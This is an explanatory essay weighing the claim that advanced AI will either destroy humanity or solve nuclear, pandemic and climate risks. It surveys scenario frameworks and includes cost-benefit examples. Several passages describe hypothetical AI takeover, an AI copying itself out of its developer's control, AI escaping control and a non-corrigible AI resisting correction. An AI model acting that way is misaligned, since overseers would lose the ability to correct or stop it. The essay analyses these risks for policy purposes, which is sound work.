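# AI futures between catastrophe and solution, and the prevention of nuclear war, pandemics and climate disaster in them

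## The claim that AI will either destroy us or solve everything

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could do more good or more harm than any earlier invention. In 2023, many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

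That statement sets the dangers side by side. Another view, the two-outcome view, puts AI above the rest. It holds that advanced AI will either cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) or solve humanity's other major problems. If this view is right, someone who spends a career on preventing nuclear war is working on a short-lived problem, because before long either nobody will be left to protect or AI will have made the work unnecessary. The view leaves out intermediate futures, in which advanced AI neither kills nor permanently disempowers humanity, the other large risks remain, and people still make the main decisions.

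Three AI terms come up often. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a similar definition. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in that work, so a chess computer does not qualify. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely joined to be one intellect. *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (Haggstrom) describes alignment as the problem of making sure that the first truly powerful AIs have goals in line with human values and give enough weight to human welfare. Haggstrom thinks alignment research lags far behind research on making AI more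 capable.

By late 2026 AI systems write software, work through long computer tasks with little supervision, and prove new theorems. In *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark compares this with image recognition. A few years ago people quickly got used to computers identifying objects in pictures, and he says they are now getting used to computers extending human knowledge. His latest example is a startup, Physical Superintelligence, whose AI proved a conjecture in quantum computing theory. Such systems do not yet meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires outdoing the best people in practically every field, and people still decide what happens to warheads, laboratories and power stations.

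### The three conventional risks

Nine states hold nuclear weapons. A large exchange would kill enormous numbers of people through blast, fire and radiation, but the aftermath could be worse. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it could cool and dry the planet for years. In some climate simulations, farming then fails across much of the world and billions starve. The main uncertainty is how the soot would behave, which nobody can estimate well. Governments are mostly responsible for prevention. They deter one another, keep crisis hotlines open and negotiate limits on arsenals. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material to detect any diversion to weapons, and a fairly small community of researchers and campaigners works on accidents and escalation.

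Pandemics have killed more people than wars, and every large one on record was probably, or at least possibly, natural. An engineered pathogen could be worse, because a designer could try to make it deadly, easily spread and slow to cause symptoms, a combination that is rare in nature. The World Health Organization and national health agencies watch for outbreaks, while vaccine developers and laboratory safety officers do much of the other work of protecting people from pandemics. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate.

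Climate change is slower than nuclear war or a pandemic. Greenhouse gases from fossil fuels and cleared land warm the planet, and the catastrophic cases involve lethal heat, simultaneous crop failures in several regions, mass displacement, and feedbacks that make the warming hard to reverse. Governments set their own emission targets under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Energy companies, engineers and city planners do most of the work of cutting emissions and adapting to warming.

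Conventional catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or civilisational damage from nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, whether or not humanity would eventually recover. A pandemic that killed most people alive would be the worst event in history, even though it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

### Why superintelligence might remove the other risks

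The two-outcome view combines two premises that people seldom state separately:

- Futures with advanced AI fall sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, with little in between.
- In the very good ones, the other large risks disappear.

The idea that the other risks disappear owes most to Nick Bostrom. In his 2003 paper he found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and he named disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also reasoned that humanity will probably have to take the risk of superintelligence sooner or later. If molecular nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies, whereas a superintelligence that came first and went well could deal with nanotechnology. The total risk therefore seemed smallest to him if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

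Bostrom makes a broader argument in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Preferred order of arrival". He writes that asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics "would be virtually eliminated" as existential risks, because a superintelligence could deploy countermeasures or spread civilisation into space. He argues that it would also eliminate or reduce many risks that people create, especially accidents, because a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes and recognises sooner when precautions are needed.

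The strength of the ordering argument depends on how much of the risk from other technologies superintelligence would remove. Let *a* be the probability that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *n* the probability that the arrival of some other technology does. If the other technology comes first, humanity survives both with probability (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*). If superintelligence comes first and removes a share *f* of the other risk, the probability is (1 − *a*)(1 − (1 − *f*)*n*), which is higher by *f* × *n* × (1 − *a*). Suppose *a* is 10% and *n* is 5%. If superintelligence removes the other risk entirely (*f* = 1), as the two-outcome view assumes, developing it first raises the probability of survival by 4.5 percentage points. If it removes only a fifth of that risk, the gain is 0.9 points.

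McAleese argues that this follows from the definition of an aligned superintelligence, which would not itself be a danger and would be powerful enough to eliminate all the others. But the power to remove a risk does not guarantee its removal. Bostrom's 2003 paper assumes that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and could bring about almost any outcome and thwart any opposition. He expected it to develop technologies including weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". An AI in that position could end the nuclear danger even if every military objected, but an AI that answers to one government among several could do so only if its own government wanted to disarm and the others agreed. Bostrom saw part of this problem, since he listed as one danger that the builders might make a superintelligence serve only a select group.

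The arithmetic also treats *a* as fixed, but it need not be. McAleese separates state risks, such as nuclear war, which accumulate while humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which spike once at a transition such as the creation of superintelligence. Waiting adds state risk but gives alignment researchers time to reduce the step risk. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each further year of work would lower that chance by about one percentage point, though he calls both estimates very uncertain. If they are right, delay lowers the total risk as long as all other existential risks together add less than about 1% a year. Natural risks add only roughly 0.0001% a year, so the case for speed has to rest on the risks people create.

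In 2014, Bostrom thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable because he judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) also compares AI with other risks, but raises a different concern. While offensive biotechnology remains unchecked, one capable and zealous person could make superintelligence irrelevant by using that technology first, and progress in computing on the way to superintelligence might make this easier. Even if AI eventually removes the biological risk, people will still face it in the years before then.

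A blunter version of the argument appears in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom (2026) answers the slogan that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. In a passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 445*, he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The abstract compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper concerns the lives and health of people now alive, and according to an introductory note, Bostrom left the question of minimising existential risk for later work. The paper therefore tells us little about whether nuclear or biological dangers would vanish, even though his reply sounds like the two-outcome view. Haggstrom finds the paper's support for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

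Some evidence of how common the belief is outside philosophy comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running series of interviews with many technologists and scientists. On existential risk they found 209 conclusions, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic. In six chains, five speakers argued roughly that humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that superintelligent or otherwise advanced AI can neutralise them, and that AI is therefore more likely to prevent self-destruction than to cause it. The destructive half of the two-outcome view was more common, with fourteen chains from twelve speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity or does it catastrophic harm. In five more chains, five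 speakers ranked climate change, nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI-enabled conflict as more credible dangers than AI takeover.

One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion, and the catalogue does not show how many people hold both halves of the view. It does show that the optimistic reasoning skips a step, going from what AI could do to what will happen and leaving out who would have to agree. Koçak and colleagues also found that opposing speakers on existential risk disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts (about two-thirds of the root disagreements) and far less about values, which suggests that evidence could change at least some of their minds.

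### Whether futures split into very good and very bad

The clearest statement of the other premise comes from people who reject it. *Against Maxipok*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarises a longer paper by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi. Maxipok is Bostrom's principle that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think this priority depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which concerns how much difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe in each possible future. Under Dichotomy, the distribution of these differences is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take", with one cluster of futures near the best, another near worthless, and few elsewhere.

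MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for the claim. The first is that any society competent enough to survive may drift towards the best arrangement. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The second is that value may have a low ceiling, so that almost any surviving civilisation reaches it. But badness probably has no matching floor, which would produce a long tail of terrible futures instead of two clusters. The third is that the best use of resources may be worth orders of magnitude more than anything else, so that a future either pursues it or achieves almost nothing of value. They do not rule this out, but reply that different groups will probably control different shares of the resources, and total value will then vary smoothly with the share that goes to the best use. They add that anyone unsure which theory is right should average over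 them, which puts some probability on outcomes between the extremes. How much depends on the weights, which the essay does not set.

Critics replied that Bostrom had offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so the fair test is whether some other rule does better. Rival governments could at least agree on a principle of avoiding the end of the world. One critic proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most things that could become permanent and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves. Another pointed out that if resources end up divided among a vast number of groups, the differences average out and most surviving futures have similar value, which would support Dichotomy. These replies are partly convincing. The strong version of Dichotomy looks hard to defend,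 but whether the weaker one is true remains an open question.

The dispute settles less about preventing nuclear war, however, than it seems to. Dichotomy concerns the value of the whole future, perhaps over millions of years, which is a separate question from whether a nuclear war can happen in 2045. In a thought experiment from Forethought, a world government cuts the risk of extinction by bioweapons from 1% to nothing, but locks in authoritarian rule and reduces the future's value by 5%. The hazard is gone, but the future has only middling value. Conversely, a civilisation could end up close to the best possible after a century in which several states kept missiles on alert and were lucky. Dichotomy would place that future in the good cluster, even though everyone who lived through the century would have had good reason to want arms control.

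Surviving AI also doesn't imply having a superintelligence to deal with the other risks. Haggstrom describes three main routes to survival, including a technical obstacle that stops AI progress and an effective moratorium. On either of these two routes, people could still have to deal with the other risks themselves.

### What has to be true for prevention to keep its point

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and other new destructive technologies among the challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, alongside AI takeover. In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one commenter held that such issues become relevant only once people can build superintelligence safely, or have agreed to accept the remaining risk. The answer was that a failure of alignment may undermine work on everything else without making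 alignment the only thing worth working on, because the likelihood of that failure and the tractability of each problem matter too. Applied to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, that answer needs four things to hold:

1. Intermediate futures are likely enough to plan for. Forecasters' probabilities bear on this directly.
2. They last long enough. A gap of two years between today's world and superintelligence leaves little time for a catastrophe, or for a treaty.
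3. The hazards persist in them. AI might make vaccines so fast that pandemics stop being catastrophic, or it might help more people to start one.
4. Human action still changes the hazards. If AI systems or a handful of their owners settle every important question, a diplomat's work may make no difference even though the danger is real.

The value of prevention in intermediate futures is roughly the product of five factors: the probability of those futures, their length in years, the annual hazard (the chance of the catastrophe in any one year), the share of that hazard people can remove, and the harm the catastrophe would do. If any factor is zero, those futures add nothing to the case for prevention. This calculation excludes the years before transformative AI arrives, when nuclear war and pandemics can happen however AI turns out.

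## Types of future between catastrophe and solution

Estimating how likely intermediate futures are, or how long they would last, requires first describing what they would look like. Several groups have drawn up lists of possible AI futures since 2023, but they disagree about what determines which future occurs: how far the technology goes, whether people can control it, how many states or companies have it, or who gains from it.

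### Worlds in which civilisation recognisably continues

Two theoretical computer scientists, Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), ask whether AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon and, if it doesn't, whether civilisation recognisably continues. They then divide the futures in which AI keeps going into good and bad ones, which gives five worlds:

- In AI-Fizzle, AI stays useful but disappoints, much as nuclear power did. Costs may rise too fast with performance, or politics may get in the way.
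- In Futurama, AI brings a revolution as big as the industrial one, but no bigger. People use AI systems as tools, and most of the harm comes from human negligence or malice.
- In AI-Dystopia, similar technology strengthens surveillance, enriches a tiny elite and takes away people's ability to refuse or subvert orders.
- In Singularia, AI systems improve themselves without needing human data or hardware, and they look after people like benevolent gods.
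- In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AI systems are hostile or indifferent to people, who die out.

In the two-outcome view, the future is either Singularia or Paperclipalypse. In the other three worlds, people still make the main decisions. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, so we can't predict which to expect from how capable AI will become. Aaronson and Barak add that the same future might look like Futurama to some people and like AI-Dystopia to others. Either world could still have missiles on alert or unsafe laboratories.

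The five worlds are deliberately extreme cases. Aaronson and Barak allow for mixtures and think humanity could move from one world to another. They assign no probabilities, though forecasters have since done so. A technical fizzle has become less plausible because AI can now prove hard theorems, an ability they included in their description of Futurama. A political fizzle, in which governments or voters hold back a technology that works, remains possible.

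### Pace, control and the number of rivals

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion mainly by how fast and how far AI will advance and whether people can keep control of it. Two of its four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In the dominance doctrine, AI advances fast and people keep control of it, so the first state or company to build superintelligence can easily disarm everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, AI advances equally fast but people lose control of it. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks without ending the system of sovereign states or the basic structure of the economy.

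Replacement is the closest of these to an intermediate future. Most of its supporters expect slow progress, but Amadori and colleagues also include essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, in this category. Both predicted dramatic advances within a few years but still described a world of states, owners and consumers, so an intermediate future doesn't require weak AI.

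Dominance, in which one government controls superintelligence, is harder to classify. People still make the main decisions, but only a few of them are involved. The nuclear danger might disappear along with the rivals' arsenals, or it might return as a struggle inside the winning state, since Amadori and colleagues think it is unclear whether such a state would remain stable.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, pays more attention to the number of competitors. CFG's *The future of AI* combines fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development to produce five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate with capable agents that still need human oversight. In Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself out of its developer's control, and frightened governments start to cooperate.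 In Arms race, the United States and China run secret state projects. In Take-off, AI systems take over their own development.

By a rough count, people still make the main decisions in eight of the ten endings. The exceptions are the two endings of Take-off, one with post-scarcity and machine-led government and the other with a loss of control. CFG chose the scenarios to be useful to policymakers, so this count isn't a probability. Several of the scenarios involve a risk of nuclear war or bioterrorism. In Diplomacy, a company asks for a ban on models as strong as its newest one because one successful jailbreak (a trick for getting round an AI's safeguards) could help terrorists make a bioweapon, and its filters catch only 95% of attempts. In one ending of Arms race, China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear standoff follows before both sides pause some military AI programmes. In the other, Chinese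 troops land, China and the US bomb each other's data centres, and the US warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

In Plateau, AI progress stalls by late 2026, but this didn't happen. A slow future would now require a later technical limit, slow adoption or deliberate restriction.

For RAND, an American policy research organisation, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, developed eight scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) they mean AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. They cross centralised or decentralised development with four results: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain, both lose, or development halts. AI systems escape human control in only one of the eight, the AGI Coup. Several others are intermediate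 futures with serious conventional danger:

- In Cold War 2, the United States and China reach rough parity, and neither feels able to slow down.
- In the Wild Frontier, AGI turns out to be cheap, so criminals and political radicals get it along with everyone else.
- In the Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, which both great powers quietly evade.
- In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears permanent inferiority and turns to military threats. Pavel and colleagues compare its position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor.

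They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and they assumed that AGI is possible and transformative, so none of the eight involves slow change.

### A decision tree for doom and abundance

People who discuss AI risk often quote a single number, p(doom), for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four probabilities:

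- *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. They set a high bar for this: machines must do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂ is the probability that such AI, once it exists, takes over, which means that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- *p*₃ is the probability that an AI which has taken over has goals in conflict with human flourishing.
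- *p*₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at the start is not corrigible, meaning that it will not correct those goals when conditions change or a mistake comes to light.

Doom can come about in two ways. The AI may be misaligned from the beginning, or it may start well and later go wrong without correcting itself. Adding the two gives

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

As an example of the second route, Growiec and Prettner suggest that very rapid growth might cause severe climate change while an AI in charge resists any change of course.

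Three benign branches share the remaining probability. The table below gives the probability of every branch under two of the paper's illustrative settings. In one, all four probabilities are 50%. In the other, transformative AI is certain and takeover is 80% likely, but *p*₃ and *p*₄ are each 10%.

| Branch | Probability | All at 50% | Takeover likely, alignment easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1 − *p*₁ | 50% | 0% |
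| Transformative AI, no takeover | *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) | 25% | 20% |
| Takeover by aligned, corrigible AI | *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄) | 6.25% | 64.8% |
| Doom, misaligned from the start | *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ | 12.5% | 8% |
| Doom, aligned at first | *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄ | 6.25% | 7.2% |

Only the takeover by aligned, corrigible AI leads to abundance, which Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia. The other benign branches bring "more of the same" or faster growth without an explosion. If every probability is 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%, the chance of abundance is about 6%, and the two branches in which people stay in charge add up to 75%. In the other setting, the chance of doom is about 15%, but abundance rises to 65% and the chance that people stay in charge falls to 20%. Two people can therefore agree about p(doom) but disagree completely about whether to plan for an intermediate future.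 Growiec and Prettner stress that these figures are illustrations, and they know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities.

The tree is less helpful on conventional risk. Growiec and Prettner assign no existential risk from AI to the branches without a takeover, although they acknowledge that accidents and malicious use by people would add some. The tree therefore has no separate branch for a nuclear war that AI had made more likely. In the cornucopia branch, they assume that the yearly risk of human extinction is zero, so the model is not independent evidence that abundance would make the other risks disappear.

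They also doubt that people could stay in charge for long after transformative AI arrived, because firms and armies that kept relying on slow human decisions would lose to competitors that stopped. If they are right, the branch without a takeover may not last many years, even if it is highly probable.

### Three families of intermediate future

These schemes overlap enough to group their intermediate futures into three families. Each family is a set of conditions, and one future can belong to more than one family. For example, two rival governments might each own an obedient AI. The scenarios contain little about emissions, so the table's entries on emissions are mostly inferences.

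| Family and examples | Who decides | What AI adds | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change: AI-Fizzle, much of Futurama, Plateau | Nuclear weapons: governments and armed forces, as now. Pathogens: health agencies, laboratories and anyone with the skill to misuse them. Emissions: governments, energy companies and consumers. | Better tools for medicine and energy; cheaper cyberattacks | A breakthrough that restarts rapid progress; a conventional catastrophe |
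| Multipolar rivalry: Arms race, Cold War 2, the Wild Frontier, the Corked Bottle | Nuclear weapons: governments that distrust each other. Pathogens: those governments, plus many developers and users if strong models spread. Emissions: each bloc for itself. | Faster weapons and less time to decide; help for would-be attackers; new targets such as data centres | War; a decisive lead for one side; AI that escapes control |
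| AI that obeys its owners: Big AI, AI-Dystopia, the dominance doctrine | Nuclear weapons: political leaders and the companies that supply them. Pathogens: whoever controls access to the strongest models. Emissions: owners and the governments they lobby. | More research, surveillance and persuasion, all for the owner's purposes; fewer people who can refuse an order | AI that stops obeying; owners who hand over decisions to keep up; political reform |

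Slow-change futures are the most like the present. In one of them, AI is a normal technology that spreads only as fast as institutions can absorb it. Preventing nuclear war, pandemics and climate disaster still depends mostly on existing treaties, agencies and habits, and AI makes some of that work easier and some of it harder.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that this requires a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough to build such an arrangement. If they are right, avoiding a great-power war is one of the conditions for a good AI future, so people cannot wait for later AI to prevent one.

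AI that obeys its owners can work as intended and still leave the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate disaster unchanged. In one ending of RAND's scenario Big AI, American companies withdraw their services from Europe in a fight over regulation, although no system malfunctions. In another RAND scenario, Authoritarian Advantage, loyal AI gives autocrats the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold. Neither scenario includes any pressure on owners to use their power to provide vaccines for other countries or reduce the number of warheads.

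### Whether the categories hide the causes

One reader of *Five Worlds of AI* objected that it sorts futures by their outcomes. Two futures that differ by one person's decision could fall into different categories, while futures with quite different causes could fall into the same one. Policymakers can't do much with a category that becomes clear only at the end. The objection also applies to RAND's grid, since "the United States gains power" is an outcome, and Pavel and colleagues concede that their two axes influence each other.

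*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should model AI futures as branching paths on which technology, politics and public reaction keep changing one another. On this account, people are unlikely to lose influence to AI smoothly and gradually. The paper describes mechanisms but does not give a full procedure for building scenarios from them.

CFG has the best reply because it started from causes. It says it began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. The nine include whether AI agents make AI research at least three times faster, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. Nine yes-or-no factors allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant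 and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It left AI's ability to undermine nuclear deterrence off the core list because it considered this a consequence of other factors.

Some of CFG's exclusions are questionable, though. It ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China in futures without automated AI research, arguing that governments would not make AI a security priority unless it was advancing explosively. But governments can race because they wrongly expect AI to be decisive, and Amadori and colleagues warn that uncertainty alone could raise tensions even if superintelligence is a long way off. People working on nuclear risk should plan for a future with slow AI progress and a bitter arms race.

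One decision can send the world into a different category of future, which is also a reason to work on prevention. The two endings of Arms race share the same history until mid-2028, when China either lands troops on Taiwan or blockades it. If real crises depend on choices like that, a diplomat or a reliable hotline could matter a great deal, even though nobody can know beforehand in which crisis.

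### Whether the period in between would be too short to matter

Another objection is that intermediate futures are possible but would end almost at once. It came up in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* traces the book's basic story, in which an AI improves itself too suddenly for anyone to correct it, to online writing from 2005 to 2008. The review in Lawfare raises what will happen before the first superhuman AI as a separate question.

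In a reply to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, one reader who broadly agreed with the book conceded that we already live in an in-between period, with AI that is superhuman at some things and childlike at others. But the reader thought humanity is adapting too slowly for this period to make much difference in the long run, whether it lasts hours or decades.

The best reply is to count the years from now rather than from the day AI first matches people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a forecast from Yudkowsky that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he is right, the transition will be short, but the years before it will be ordinary ones, with ordinary governments, missiles and laboratories. There may not be many of those years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and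 Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid self-improvement, moved its median estimates later, towards 2030.

Much could also happen in a short period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological progress compressed into a decade, which would bring both new weapons and new medicines sooner. It argues against leaving every problem to a later, aligned superintelligence, because some problems arrive early, some opportunities close early, and some measures take time to work.

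Yudkowsky, who expects extinction by default, advocates a worldwide halt to AI development, enforced by military means if necessary, as Aaronson and Barak note. A successful halt would prolong the period before either catastrophe or solution, and nuclear war, pandemics and climate disaster would remain risks throughout it. The review *i enjoyed most of iabied* distinguishes the unqualified title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from a narrower claim about AI built with techniques like today's. The narrower claim also supports waiting until better techniques exist. So people who fear that this period will be short have good reason to try to prolong it, and they need peace between the great powers to do so.

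Aaronson and Barak go further, arguing that it may make sense to concentrate on the other worlds however likely extinction is, because ordinary regulation would delay Paperclipalypse by a few years at most. Their conclusion is too strong if alignment research can lower the probability of extinction, as Growiec and Prettner argue.

The objection does have force against work that takes effect slowly. If superintelligence is three years away, a clean power station that opens next year will prevent almost no warming before then, whereas a crisis hotline could stop a war next month. Someone confident of such a short timeline should favour measures that take effect quickly, but even a modest probability of a long halt, or of a world of rival powers that lasts for decades, is a reason to keep building the power station too.

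## AI that obeys governments and companies that neglect catastrophic risk

If companies and governments own AI systems that reliably do what they ask, how much these systems reduce conventional catastrophic risk depends on what their owners want and what they will pay to get it.

### Intent alignment

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what their employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because they wrongly believe their employer prefers them to oranges is badly informed but aligned. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research,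 Christiano used a more specific name for this property, intent alignment.

Christiano's definition of alignment is narrower than Haggstrom's because it leaves out the problem of working out which goals are right. He thought broader definitions would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

An AI's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. When the principal is an organisation, even "what H wants" becomes unclear. A health ministry may want a stockpile of masks while the finance ministry wants a smaller deficit. An obedient AI would presumably follow whoever has the authority to settle the dispute, and that may be the person who cut the stockpile's budget.

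An obedient AI can still warn the people it obeys. On Christiano's account, an aligned AI also tries to do what its principal wants when it decides whether to ask a question, so it might raise a danger that it expects the principal to care about. This would help a minister who has never heard of the danger more than one who knows about it and has decided that prevention costs too much.

### Why states and firms underinvest

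Economists mostly explain this neglect by a mismatch between the people who pay for prevention and the people who benefit. If a laboratory leaks a dangerous virus, it may lose staff, money and its reputation, but nearly all the deaths will be among people who have no connection with it. A power company's emissions likewise harm mostly people outside the company, so its managers may know exactly how much damage they are doing and still have no financial reason to stop.

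Courts can partly correct a company's neglect of catastrophic risk by making it pay damages. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth. If a disaster would already bankrupt the company, one a hundred times worse would cost the owners no more. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof.

Governments have a different problem, because their officials serve for only a few years. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, a minister who expects to serve four years has about a 0.4% chance of being in office when it happens. The minister can therefore cut prevention and almost certainly avoid the consequences, but would almost certainly have nothing to show voters for funding it. If a preventive measure takes six years to work, all of its benefit comes after the minister has left.

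Governments also wait for each other to act. Lower emissions and early detection of outbreaks protect even countries that contributed nothing, so each country does best if the others pay. A country that acts alone may also burden its industries with costs that foreign competitors avoid.

Governments and companies can neglect catastrophic risk without AI, malice or even ignorance, and governments have left known remedies for both pandemics and climate change unused. An AI that faithfully advises a company or a finance ministry would make the same calculations, probably with fewer mistakes.

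### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm's activity carries a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The firm can lose at most $100 billion, which is everything it has. A safety measure that costs $1 billion a year would halve the risk.

Let *p* be the yearly probability of the disaster, *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes and *c* its yearly cost. If the disaster does harm *D* to society as a whole, the measure is worth buying for society when

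*r* × *p* × *D* > *c*

The firm can lose only *L*, so the measure is worth buying for the firm when

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Halving the risk saves society an expected $5 billion a year (0.5 × 0.1% × $10 trillion), five times the cost. The firm itself saves only $50 million, so it does nothing. The table adds two cases in which AI changes these numbers.

| Case | Yearly risk | Cost of halving it | Gain to society | Gain to the firm | Does the firm pay? | Risk afterwards |
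|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | No | 0.1% |
| AI cuts the cost tenfold | 0.1% | $100 million | $5 billion | $50 million | No | 0.1% |
| AI also expands the activity tenfold | 1% | $100 million | $50 billion | $500 million | Yes | 0.5% |

Making the measure ten times cheaper doesn't change the firm's decision, because the price is still twice the firm's gain. In the last case, AI has also made the activity itself cheaper or more profitable, so the firm does ten times as much of it and the risk rises to 1%. Halving the risk is now worth more to the firm than the measure costs, so the firm buys it and the risk falls to 0.5%. An observer would see the firm start to spend heavily on safety, even though the risk is five times what it was at the beginning.

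The last case assumes that protecting the larger activity costs no more than protecting the smaller one. If the cost instead grows tenfold with the activity, it returns to $1 billion, so the firm buys nothing and the risk stays at 1%. The case also assumes that the firm can halve the risk only once. If it could buy further halvings at $100 million a year each, it would buy three in all and stop at 0.125%, still slightly above the original risk. Nine halvings would be worth the price to society as a whole and would reduce the risk to about 0.002%.

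### Making prevention cheaper, risks clearer and owners liable

AI may make neglected risks cheap to reduce, which is one reason for optimism. Whether a lower cost is enough to make the principal act depends on how much of the harm it would bear. A country that would suffer a tenth of the $10 trillion gains $500 million a year from halving the original risk. If the measure costs $1 billion, the country waits for others to act, but at $100 million it gains by paying for the measure even if nobody else contributes. A country that would suffer only one percent of the harm, like the firm, does nothing at either cost. Cheaper prevention therefore helps most with large countries, provided that ministers care about benefits that may come after they leave office.

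AI may also make risks easier to see, but this may not change what the firm does. Suppose the firm had put its annual risk at 0.01%, a tenth of the true figure. An honest AI adviser would correct this, and the firm's estimate of its gain from the measure would rise from $5 million to $50 million, still less than the measure costs. The information is more useful to outsiders such as regulators, insurers and neighbours, who can put pressure on the firm once they know the true risk. However, an AI that works only for the firm might keep the analysis confidential if its managers asked.

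Liability directly affects whether the measure is worth buying, because it changes how much the firm stands to lose. At the original price of $1 billion, the firm would buy the measure only if it stood to lose at least $2 trillion. Once AI has cut the price to $100 million, a potential loss of $200 billion is enough. In this example, neither doubling the firm's potential loss nor cutting the price tenfold is enough alone, but together they just make the measure worth buying. A government could increase the potential loss by making the firm hold more capital or by making its parent company liable too.

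Compulsory insurance is another possibility. If an insurer had to cover damage up to $1 trillion, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would cut the premium by $500 million. The firm would then buy the measure at the lower price, but not at the original one.

But insurers can go bankrupt too, so part of a $10 trillion loss would still fall on the victims or the taxpayer. Insurers also need a believable estimate of the risk, which is hard to get for a disaster that has never happened. Better AI forecasting could help. A government could avoid the bankruptcy problem by requiring the safety measure by law, but then officials who will soon leave office would have to pass the law and pay inspectors to enforce it.

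### Duties that developers give their models

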